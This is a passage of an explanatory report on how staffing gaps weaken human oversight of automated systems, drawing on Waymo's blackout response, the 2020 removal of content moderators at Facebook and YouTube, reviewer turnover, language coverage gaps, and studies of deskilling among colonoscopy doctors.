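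The harm also depends on what a car does while it waits. A Waymo car that gets no answer does not cross the intersection, even if it is standing in a traffic lane. Other companies describe different arrangements in their replies to Senator Edward Markey, who questioned seven firms about remote assistance in February 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that an Aurora driverless truck must stay safe even if no assistant responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors in real time how busy its assistants are. If they are too busy, it brings in more, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither reply includes evidence from a surge like San Francisco's.

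Waymo told Markey in its reply that it forecasts requests by city and time of day, staffs overlapping shifts around the clock, and spreads its assistants over four sites in the United States and the Philippines. If one site fails, the others take over its work. If a car loses contact with the assistants, it can look for a safe place to pull over. These precautions protect against missing staff or a broken connection. On 20 December, by Waymo's account, the assistants were working and answering requests but received too many. Extra sites help with such a surge only if they have idle staff, and a forecast based on ordinary Saturdays would not have predicted it.

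### What Waymo changed and what it withheld

Waymo's main fixes reduce the number of questions its cars ask. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that managers can act sooner. At the March hearing, its representatives said that hotline staff had received more training and that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents. When asked how many people the company had hired to handle surges, they gave no number.

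Reducing the number of questions cars ask can be more effective than adding staff. If cars in a blackout ask a quarter as often, 70 assistants can do work that would otherwise take 280. But this remedy addresses dark traffic signals, and after an earthquake cars would also meet debris, closed roads and traffic moving in unusual ways. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argued that regulators should demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake, and Cummings called for backup remote operations. Myrna Melgar, the city supervisor who chaired the hearing, told KQED that Waymo's support was adequate "for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

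Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said at the hearing that the company can increase the supply of assistants as demand rises. How fast it can do so depends on how many trained people are in reserve. Waymo requires assistants to pass a test for each type of request before they handle it live, and to recertify every six months. When a blackout starts, it can therefore call in only people who already hold a current certificate, and cannot move office staff to the queue.

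Waymo declined to tell the city how long disabled cars had blocked traffic, how many assistants it had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase capacity. The company had also treated its staffing ratios as confidential in its letter to Markey, even though it published the worldwide totals the same day. Those totals give only an average, but to judge the company's readiness, the city would need to know how many assistants are available at 5 p.m. on a Saturday and how many more can start within half an hour.

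Waymo also kept the number of stoppages confidential at first. In January, a Waymo representative told the state commission only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the count three weeks later. The rest of the industry is no more open about demand for its assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene.

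California's Department of Motor Vehicles knew about immobilised cars only from social media and news reports, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report each case and state whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, which would help regulators distinguish a surge from unrelated breakdowns. The new regulations also set a 30-second limit for answering first responders' calls, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A limit met only on average would not have helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, so the rule's usefulness depends largely on whether companies have to meet it during emergencies.

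Waymo's fleet has meanwhile grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 4,488 cars in late November. At February's ratio, a fleet that size would need about 105 assistants on duty. Waymo expects its cars to need less help per mile as the software improves, so fewer assistants may be enough on an ordinary day. But the size of a surge depends on how many cars are in the same city when something happens that the software has not learned to handle.

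No source shows that holiday leave caused the shortage, although the blackout fell on the last Saturday before Christmas. Neither Waymo nor the city has blamed leave, and the jump in requests could have overwhelmed a full shift. Larger bodies of evidence are needed to judge whether thin staffing at weekends and holidays does harm.

### Weekend deaths in hospitals

Medicine has the most data. In 2001, Chaim Bell and Donald Redelmeier found that patients admitted to hospital at weekends were more likely to die, and suggested that hospitals had too few doctors on duty. Researchers have since published more than 600 studies of this "weekend effect". *Changes in weekend and weekday care quality of emergency medical admissions*, a study of 20 English hospitals, cites a pooled analysis of 68 of these studies, covering 640 million admissions. That analysis found a 16% higher risk of death for weekend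 admissions.

The British government blamed a shortage of hospital doctors, particularly consultants (senior specialists). *Weekend specialist intensity and admission mortality in acute hospital trusts in England* reports that England's health service published ten standards for seven-day care in 2013, six of which required consultants or other senior decision makers to direct or deliver care.

The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the policy implies. *The ‘weekend effect’ in acute medicine*, the plan for a study of how hospitals work at weekends, says researchers have linked nurse staffing to mortality but calls the association with specialist staffing "less clear". Weekend patients are also sicker on average than weekday patients, and hospitals admit fewer people at weekends even though about as many come to the emergency department.

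Differences between patients can produce a weekend effect even when care is the same. Suppose a hospital admits 1,000 seriously ill patients on weekdays, of whom 100 die, and 1,000 milder cases, of whom 10 die. Its weekday death rate is 110 ÷ 2,000, or 5.5%. At weekends it admits another 1,000 seriously ill patients, of whom 100 die, but only 500 milder cases, of whom 5 die. Its weekend death rate is 105 ÷ 1,500, or 7%. That is 27% higher, although both types of patient were as likely to survive as on weekdays.

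Adjusting for such differences shrinks the effect but does not always remove it. *The Weekend Effect on In-Hospital Mortality* examined 13 years of admissions to an internal medicine ward in Slovakia, where 15.6% of weekend patients died, compared with 10.5% of weekday patients. Weekend patients' odds of death were 58% higher before adjustment and 31% higher after. *Examining the weekend effect across ICU performance metrics* notes that other studies have found the effect among patients with planned admissions, which is hard to explain by emergencies alone.

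Weekend care may therefore be worse in some hospitals, and staffing may be one reason, but the 16% does not measure deaths caused by absent specialists. A company could similarly overattribute its own reviewers' errors to staffing. If they make more errors on Saturdays, the cause might be a smaller team or harder cases, and the company can tell which only by comparing similar cases at different staffing levels.

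### Attackers who choose the hour

Unlike an illness, a cyberattack can be timed for a weekend, when staff are away. On 31 August 2021, shortly before the Labor Day holiday, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned organisations about ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until they pay. The agencies said attackers had launched serious attacks on other holidays and weekends that year, "when offices are normally closed" (CISA, 2021). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, quotes the advisory's examples, which include the Mother's Day and Independence Day weekends.

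High average cover offers little protection against an attacker who can choose when to strike. Suppose a company has no qualified reviewer on duty for 10 of the 168 hours in a week. If accidents happened at random times, about 6% would fall in those hours. An attacker who knew the roster could make every attempt during them, so the company might report 94% cover and still have no qualified reviewer on duty for any of the attacks.

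The agencies' warning is weaker evidence than a comparison of attack rates, because it lists attacks that happened at weekends and holidays without establishing that they were more common then or that the attackers chose those days because of staffing. The agencies also had no specific intelligence about an attack over the coming Labor Day, and their warning concerned computer security teams, not people who review AI decisions. Still, anyone who wants to get a fraudulent payment or a banned video past a reviewer has the same reason to try when the reviewer is away.

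The agencies advised organisations to identify security staff who could "surge" at weekends and on holidays. CISA's *Reminder for Critical Infrastructure to Stay Vigilant Against Threats During Holidays* (November 2021) added that response plans should list whom to contact. Having a number to call is not enough, as San Francisco's dispatchers found with Waymo. An organisation can test its list by calling the numbers unannounced on a holiday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone with the skill and authority to act.

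## When platforms sent their moderators home in 2020

The San Francisco blackout overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants for one evening, but in March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic took most of the large social media platforms' moderators away from their desks for weeks or months. Facebook (now Meta) announced on 16 March that it would work with its vendors to send home all contract workers who reviewed content, with pay, according to Reuters' *Facebook to send content review contract workers home amid virus concerns* (2020). That month, YouTube also announced that its automated systems would start removing some content without human review.

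Facebook (2020) told a British parliamentary committee that about 35,000 people worked on its safety and security, and that around half of them reviewed content directly. Many could not do this work from home. According to Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation*, some moderators lacked the necessary equipment, users' posts would be viewed outside a controlled office, and people would have to look at disturbing material without proper psychological support, perhaps with children in the room. All of them were still on the payroll, so a count of employees would have shown no shortage. Spreading the work over several vendors and cities did not help much, because the pandemic closed offices in many countries at once.

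Meanwhile, the workload grew. Use of Facebook's apps was surging, and the platforms were under pressure to remove false health claims, according to Michigan Public's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* (2020). Facebook moved its most sensitive work, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, from contractors to full-time employees and assigned more people to it. By mid-May, most of its reviewers could work from home, so its figures for April to June average the worst weeks with a partial recovery.

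Sending moderators home in 2020 was about as close to a natural experiment as the field has. The reviewers left because of a virus, rather than a budget cut or new software, and several of the companies affected published figures from before and after. But no large platform kept its moderators at their desks for comparison, and the pandemic also changed what people posted. The most convincing figures are those that fell when reviewers left and rose when they came back.

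### Suicide and self-injury content

Facebook publishes the number of pieces of content it acts on each quarter, for instance by removing them. Two categories moved in opposite directions during 2020:

| Content acted on | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |
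| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million | 26.9 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million | 6.6 million |

In the first full quarter without most reviewers, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell by nearly half on Facebook and by almost four fifths on Instagram. The Next Web's *Facebook blames COVID-19 for reduced action on suicide, self-injury* (2020) reports that Instagram's actions on child nudity and sexual exploitation fell from about 1 million to 479,400. Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, attributed these decreases to having fewer reviewers. When actions on suicide and self-injury content rose at the end of the year, Rosen credited "increased reviewer capacity" in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021).

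Reviewers affect these totals by deciding individual cases, and their decisions also improve the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies, as Rosen (2020) explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*. If a reviewer confirms that an image breaks the rules, the software can remove other copies of it. One missing decision may therefore leave many copies online, which could help explain why the totals fell so steeply.

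With fewer reviewers, Facebook and Instagram left up some of this content that they would otherwise have removed. The failure was limited because the software kept working and the remaining reviewers took the most harmful posts first. On Facebook, actions on child nudity and exploitation rose from 8.6 million to 9.5 million.

The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) notes that Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019. The total fell to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020, although reviewers were away for only about the last two weeks of March. Even if Facebook had acted on nothing in those weeks, the total would have fallen only to about 4.2 million. Something else caused most of that drop, and it may have contributed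 to the second-quarter drop too.

These totals also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to staffing. On a press call transcribed in Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Q4 2021* (2021), Rosen attributed a drop in child exploitation removals in late 2020 to a technical fault in the matching software and an unusually high count the previous quarter, when some of this content had gone viral.

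In the first half of 2020, Twitter's enforcement fell in several areas but rose in one where it had added staff. Twitter acted on 49% fewer accounts for promoting suicide or self-harm than in the previous six months, and on 34% fewer for abuse. Actions for hateful conduct fell by 35%, although Twitter had widened that rule in March to cover more kinds of dehumanising language. Enforcement against child sexual exploitation rose by 68%, which Twitter attributed to larger teams and more operational capacity. Twitter may have expanded those teams because it was already finding more such material, so the contrast isn't a clean test of the effect of staffing. Still, a general change in what people posted would not easily explain it.

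### No appeals and no measure of what got through

A fall in removals can mean that a platform is missing more harmful posts or that people are posting fewer of them. To tell the difference, Facebook uses prevalence, the percentage of all views that go to content that breaks a rule. Rosen said on the press call that prevalence was the company's main measure of enforcement because it captures "what we missed".

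In the second quarter of 2020, Facebook could not calculate prevalence for violent content or adult nudity. The measure would have been particularly useful that quarter, because actions on violent content had fallen from 25.4 million to 15.1 million. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gave only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, which would have stayed the same if the true figure had doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%.

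Rosen (2020) had warned of the gap in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition*, writing that Facebook had put removing harmful content ahead of measuring its efforts. The choice was understandable, because measuring something rare takes a lot of labour. To estimate a prevalence of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check a simple random sample of about 192,000 views. At 20 seconds each, that would take more than 1,000 hours, nearly all of them spent on harmless posts. Companies can sample more efficiently, but the work remains considerable. U.S. Bank had stopped testing below its alert cut-offs because the results were unwelcome. Facebook's stated reason was more respectable, but it too could no longer tell how much it was missing.

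Facebook also cut back appeals. In March it told users that they could still register disagreement with a decision but that it probably wouldn't review the content again, according to *as content moderators go home content could go down* (2020), a post by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video. Rosen later wrote that the company did review many of these complaints and restored content where appropriate, but Instagram's official number of appeals for April to June was zero.

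The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compared how many posts Instagram restored before and after it sent moderators home. In the first quarter of 2020, users successfully appealed 16,200 removals in the child nudity and exploitation category, about 1.6% of the total. At the same rate, Instagram would have restored about 7,800 in the second quarter, but it restored 10. The software probably had not become almost perfect, so most people whose innocent posts it removed, such as family photographs, likely had no remedy.

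Facebook found some errors without appeals. Gizmodo reports that the company restored 533,000 posts removed as terrorist content and 135,000 removed as organised hate, apparently without processing any appeals in either category. Totals that large suggest that engineers found a fault and reversed its effects in bulk. This works for batches of identical mistakes, but correcting a one-off mistake depends on a person looking at the post.

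### YouTube's choice between two kinds of error

YouTube's software normally flags videos, and human reviewers decide whether to remove many of them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes two options the company saw when it had few reviewers. It could limit enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep decisions accurate but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove more videos by itself, knowing that some of them broke no rule. YouTube chose the second, in effect defaulting to removal. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

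YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June. For the previous quarter, TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million removals, while Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In a Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million. The larger figure is better supported. WARC (2020), a marketing research company, took the same figure from YouTube's own report for that quarter, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of corrections to the published data, lists no later revision. Removals therefore rose by 87%, a little less than the "more than double" in YouTube's announcement.

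| | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals upheld | 25% | 49% |

The appeal totals come from BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown* (2020). YouTube's announcement gives the share upheld as 25% and then 50%, which matches the table after rounding. Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020) reported 108,779 appeals and 23,471 reinstatements for the last quarter of 2019, or 22%, so the 25% rate was not unusually low. YouTube later changed how it counts appeals and reinstatements. WARC puts removals in the first quarter of 2020 about 2 million below normal, so the increase over a normal quarter was closer to 40%.

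Uploaders appealed about the same share of YouTube's removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. This is good evidence that the software made more mistakes without people checking it, but it doesn't show how many. YouTube reversed 161,000 removals, so at least that many were wrong. If the 97% of removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 5.6 million. The real total is surely lower, because people who have broken a rule have less reason to appeal.

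YouTube's description of its normal process suggests that the true number was well above the minimum. YouTube says that each quarter its reviewers check millions of videos flagged by software and find that they break no rule. In the spring of 2020, many flagged videos went unchecked, so the 5.3 million additional removals presumably included some videos that a reviewer would have cleared.

The arrangement saved a great deal of labour. Software first detected about 10.8 million of the removed videos, and reviewing only the 325,439 appeals required about one decision for every 33 of those videos. YouTube also assigned extra staff to handle an expected rise in appeals, whereas Instagram lost both its first check and its appeals process to the same staff shortage. An organisation that removes first and reviews later can manage with far fewer people, provided it keeps enough staff to handle complaints.

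YouTube also limited the harm a mistaken removal could do to an uploader. It did not issue strikes, penalties that can eventually lead to the loss of a channel, for videos removed without human review unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Twitter promised not to suspend any account permanently based on automated decisions alone. Both companies let software take the steps that were easiest to reverse and left the rest to people.

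YouTube could restore a video it had wrongly removed but could not undo the effect of a harmful one on people who had already watched it, which favours over-removal where the content might get a child hurt. According to the BBC, three quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer, so in most cases few people saw a harmful video before it disappeared, and few lost access to an innocent one. But a video with few views can still be valuable. EFF points out that software is poor at distinguishing terrorist propaganda from recordings that document violence, and that it therefore removes evidence of war crimes, with much of the harm falling on Muslim and Arab communities. A witness who uploads such a recording may be unable to appeal, or may not know that it has been removed.

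### Why hate speech removals rose

Facebook's hate speech removals more than doubled in the spring of 2020, even though fewer reviewers were working. Rosen attributed the increase to better detection in English and expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Actions against terrorist content also rose, from 6.3 million to 8.7 million.

Better detection probably explains most of the increase in removals. If the software had removed more because nobody was there to overrule it, as happened on YouTube, the number should have fallen as reviewers returned. Instead, it stayed at about 22 million in the third quarter and rose to 26.9 million in the fourth.

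Facebook also reported that its software had found 95% of this hate speech before any user reported it, up from 89%. The rate seems to have risen because the software found far more by itself, while removals of content that users reported first held steady at about 1.1 million in each quarter (11% of 9.6 million, then 5% of 22.5 million). The totals are needed to interpret the rate because it can also rise when a platform has fewer people to deal with user reports, and it would reach 100% if the platform ignored them all.

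It is unclear how many of the 22.5 million removals were mistakes, because the appeals that might have revealed them were largely unavailable. In an open letter that November, Facebook moderators and other employees argued that the company's algorithms could not recognise satire or separate journalism from disinformation (Michigan Public, 2020). They were in dispute with the company about returning to the office and had an interest in showing that they were indispensable, but YouTube's reversed removals make their complaint plausible.

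Facebook could have estimated the error rate of its removals by reviewing a small random sample. If about 10% of removals were wrong, a sample of roughly 865 would have given an estimate to within two percentage points. At 3 minutes each, the reviews would have taken about 43 hours, far less than measuring the prevalence of violating content requires.

Missing reviewers did not cause every error that spring. In March, Facebook blocked links to mainstream news sites as spam, and some users blamed the switch to automated review. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, said the cause was a technical error in a separate system. Automated moderation has also advanced greatly since 2020, so although these figures show what happened when people suddenly left, they are a poor guide to current software's error rate.

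### The loss of training data

Most of the harm described so far could end when reviewers came back. Their absence also affected the software, which learns from their decisions, and that damage took longer to appear. On 24 February 2021, almost a year after the moderators went home, Facebook policy manager Varun Reddy told a company briefing that the drop in human review had changed how effective the AI was over time (Quartz, 2021). Reviewer numbers had improved significantly by then, but Reddy could say only that he hoped the systems would return to "full efficacy" in the coming weeks and months.

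The timing made the loss of moderators worse, because software trained on past decisions performs badly on new subjects, and in 2020 people were posting about a new disease. *The role of AI in addressing misinformation on social media platforms* (2021), by the British government advisory body CDEI, reports on a discussion with Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and outside experts. It identifies new phenomena such as COVID-19 as especially difficult for algorithms. In the report, the platforms acknowledged that relying more on automation had led them to wrongly identify substantially more content as misinformation.

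Reddy gave no figures, and other Facebook executives were describing rapid progress at the time. On the press call 13 days earlier, Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, said the share of bullying and harassment that the software found before users reported it had risen from 16% to almost 49% during 2020. Both accounts can be true, since new methods may have improved the software overall while a lack of recent examples made it worse than it would otherwise have been, perhaps in particular languages or categories. Facebook's published totals would not separate the two effects. Reddy had little reason to volunteer a weakness in the company's products, which makes the admission credible, but the size of the damage is unknown.

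Appeals could replace some of the missing examples. Each of YouTube's 325,439 appeals let it compare a person's judgement with the software's. But uploaders appeal only against removals, so these cases could help train the software to remove fewer innocent videos, but not to catch the harmful ones it had missed. To find those, YouTube still needed reviewers to look at videos that were online.

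## Turnover and the loss of expertise

Most of the moderators Facebook sent home in March 2020 could work again within a few months, and they already knew the job. When a reviewer resigns, the employer loses that knowledge permanently. If the employer hires a replacement the same week, headcount and utilisation stay the same, but the new reviewer still has to learn the rules and the kinds of mistake the software tends to make.

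### How much of a team is new

A simple approximation gives the share of a team that is still learning:

share of novices = yearly turnover × years needed to become competent

A team of 100 reviewers with 60% annual turnover replaces 30 people every six months. If a new reviewer needs six months to become competent, 30% of the team is inexperienced at any time.

The approximation assumes that the team stays the same size, loses people at an even rate through the year, and immediately fills each vacancy with a beginner who stays at least until they are competent. If novices and veterans are equally likely to leave, some of the year's hires only replace other recent hires, and the share of novices is about 26%. If ten of the 100 posts change hands every two months and the other 90 never do, turnover is still 60%, but only 10% of the team is new. Growth raises the share of novices, because a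 growing team hires more people than it loses. To judge how experienced a team is, a manager should therefore count the reviewers with under six months' service as well as the departures.

In the earlier example, 33 reviewers received 30 person-hours of work every hour. If ten of them are novices who work at half speed, the team does the work of 28 experienced people, and the backlog grows by 40 cases an hour. It grows faster when experienced reviewers spend time coaching the novices. If the novices instead keep up by checking less, the team makes more errors. For example, if experienced reviewers miss 10% of the software's mistakes and novices miss 30%, a team with 30% novices misses 16%.

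Certification tests like Waymo's keep novices away from real cases, but until the recruits pass, the team has 23 reviewers on duty instead of 33. The employer can at least see this shortage on the roster.

### What is known about moderators' turnover

The 60% in these examples is an assumption, because few public figures exist on moderators' turnover. One is in the *2025 Annual Report* of TaskUs, an American vendor with about 65,500 workers, whose work includes moderating content, investigating fraud and helping self-driving cars on difficult roads. In 2025, 26.6% of employees with more than 180 days at the company left voluntarily. If the job takes six months to learn, the approximation gives 13% novices at that rate.

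The true share of staff who leave is probably higher than the figure TaskUs reports, which omits dismissals and everyone who quit in the first 180 days. The company has to fill those vacancies too. The figure also covers the whole workforce, including customer service staff. The division that contains content moderation brings in only about a quarter of revenue. TaskUs presents the figure as evidence that its employees are happy, but in the same filing it warns investors that the stress of moderation work and the bad publicity around it may make staff harder to recruit and keep.

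*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 current and former moderators in Africa, nearly all of whom had worked on Facebook, Instagram or TikTok content for vendors. About half had less than two years' experience, and only 20 had more than three. These figures don't give a turnover rate, because 62% of respondents had left the job and the rest were still adding to their time in it. The researchers recruited through online groups of moderators, which people who quit after a few weeks may never have joined, so the survey probably misses the shortest stays.

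In the survey, moderators with more years in the job also reported lower well-being, by about 1.5 points on a scale from 7 to 35 for each step up in length of service (for example, from 1–2 years to 2–3 years). Over half of all respondents reported psychological distress in the two most severe categories. Such a survey cannot prove that the job caused the distress, but an employer that wants experienced moderators has to consider that longer service may harm them. Pay and contracts also affect how long moderators stay.

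### Evidence from a factory

The best evidence that turnover damages quality comes from electronics manufacturing. *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* (Moon, Loyalka et al., 2020) studied a factory complex in China that made a premium mobile device for a large consumer technology company. The study traced nearly 50 million devices to the assembly line and week in which they were made, then counted how many needed repair or replacement over at least four years of use. Staff records showed how many workers quit each of the 44 lines each week.

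Poor management in a given week might cause both resignations and poor work, so simply comparing high-turnover weeks with low-turnover weeks could mislead. The researchers instead compared the weeks before and after the monthly pay week. Workers tended to wait for their pay before quitting, so turnover averaged 2.9% in the week before the pay week and 9.3% in the week after it. Devices made in the week after were 10.2% more likely to fail than devices made in the week before. If 5% of devices normally failed, the rate would rise to about 5.5%.

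The researchers then used the payday pattern as an instrumental variable to estimate the effect of turnover itself. Each additional percentage point of weekly turnover raised failures by 0.74% to 0.79%. The estimate changed little when they adjusted for workload and was slightly lower when they adjusted for component quality.

The method works only if payday affects the devices solely through resignations, but payday could also change attendance or concentration among the workers who stay. To check, the researchers left out the weeks after payday and compared different lines in the same week. Lines that lost more workers still produced more faulty devices, but the effect per percentage point of turnover was only about a quarter to a little over half as large as in the payday estimate. Turnover therefore seems to do harm throughout the month. The larger payday estimate may reflect the disruption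 of losing many people at once, or some other effect of payday.

All of these devices had passed the factory's tests, and the company did not know about the connection until the researchers found it. The published version of *The Hidden Cost of Worker Turnover* puts the associated costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. A review team could be in the same position if its quality checks look only at obvious errors.

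Moon and colleagues propose two explanations. Beginners replace experienced workers, and the replacement disrupts everyone because supervisors have to train the newcomers and veterans have to move to the critical workstations. Moon also told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that a team is more than its individual members, even where a company "may be able to replace people easily and quickly".

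The study is seriously limited as evidence about human oversight, because the factory's tests involved no human judgement. Workers put each device into a machine that signalled pass or fail, so the results reflect how well people assembled the devices and don't measure how well inexperienced people inspect.

The factory's turnover was also far higher than most offices would tolerate, averaging 5.1% a week, or about 265% a year. A review team with 60% yearly turnover loses about 1.2% of its people a week. If turnover affected errors at the same rate as in the factory, that would add less than 1% to the team's errors. The effect on reviewers could be much larger, because manufacturers simplify assembly tasks so that newcomers can learn them quickly, while a moderator has to interpret long policies and unfamiliar slang. But this argument rests only on the nature of the work and needs testing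 on reviewers.

### Languages with few moderators or none

An average turnover rate matters less when only one or two people have a particular skill. Denmark's Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams, including moderators' qualifications and language skills.

Tonneau and colleagues, in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, used these reports to compare YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter), Snapchat and LinkedIn. They averaged the number of moderators each platform reported per language between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, counting zero if a platform listed nobody for an official EU language. To compare the number of moderators with the amount of content, they also estimated how much people post in each language on X and YouTube,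 using 375 million tweets and about 26,000 randomly chosen videos.

YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. The other three did not:

| Platform | EU users with no moderator for their national language |
|---|---|
| X | about 16 million |
| LinkedIn | about 8 million |
| Snapchat | about 7 million |

X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although it had 78 times as many posts in Italian. The Media Leader, a trade publication, reports that for the same amount of content, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and Spanish. YouTube had more moderators per video for most of the EU languages it covered than for English.

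These figures overstate the gap in some ways. A moderator listed under one language may read another, and translation software can help with simple cases. Many people also post in a language other than their country's own. In the countries affected by X's gaps, the languages without moderators accounted for an average of 31% of tweets. But the reports do not give moderators' shifts, so even a language with several moderators may lack cover at night. The study's most recent counts are two years old, so the current numbers may be quite different.

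Bulgarian had more moderators per post than Italian, but two teams of the same size are equally exposed to resignations, however much each has to review. Suppose a language has one moderator and turnover is 60% a year, so that a trained moderator stays for an average of 20 months. If the company needs three months to hire a successor and three more to train them, the language has no competent moderator for 6 months out of every 26, or 23% of the time. At TaskUs's turnover rate of 26.6%, it would have none for about 12% of the time.

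Keeping one such moderator on duty around the clock takes about six people, as calculated earlier. If each of the six posts lacks a competent moderator 23% of the time, and departures are independent, all six have competent moderators only 21% of the time (0.77⁶). Colleagues can cover one vacancy by working overtime, but they can't do so for long if a second person leaves.

When a company's last moderator for a language leaves, nobody remains who can train a successor or judge whether the successor's decisions are right. A manager who does not read Bulgarian, for example, can count the posts a new Bulgarian-language moderator handles but cannot tell how many of the decisions are wrong.

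### Whether skills fade among those who stay

A team can also lose competence while keeping all its staff, if people who work with AI become worse at doing the task unaided. This would matter whenever the AI is unavailable or a reviewer has to notice something the AI missed.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) brought this worry to wide attention. It examined the work of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics who look for growths in the bowel with a camera. All were veterans, with an average of 27.6 years' experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and in the three months after. The share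 in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, but the true fall could be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

The doctors may have become used to having the software look for them, but their workload also changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose 74%, from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, so they could not tell whether the doctors were hurrying. If the doctors were hurrying, the fall was an effect of overload, as described earlier, rather than a loss of skill.

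In the months after the software arrived, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the original 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance. But if the doctors had lost only their ability to work unaided, they should have done at least as well with AI as they did before it arrived. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

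Pedersen, Mori and colleagues ran a larger trial in Norway, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). Thirteen doctors carried out 5,013 examinations in three stages: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whereas the Polish study counted adenomas of any size, so the figures below can be compared within each row but not between rows.

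| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after working with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss of skill, although the result for the experienced group is also compatible with a modest decline of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any effect might therefore wear off once doctors stop using the software. Most reviewers are like the Polish doctors, because they work with the AI every day and need their own judgement when it is wrong.

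A Japanese study also tested doctors while AI was still in use around them, and found no decline over three years. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 patients examined in rooms with AI with the same number examined in rooms without it, all at one hospital. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve even without the software.

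A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out a different pattern in the same data. Doctors in the rooms without AI found invasive cancer more than twice as often, and they also found more large adenomas. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths. The study was not designed to test this, and the patients were not assigned at random, but the pattern suggests that a review team could catch more problems in total while missing more of the serious ones.

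*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. It lists seasonal changes and a different mix of patients among the other possible explanations for that study's result. Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk, but the evidence for it is weak. If the Polish result is right, occasional practice may not prevent deskilling, since those doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI.

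### Where future experts come from

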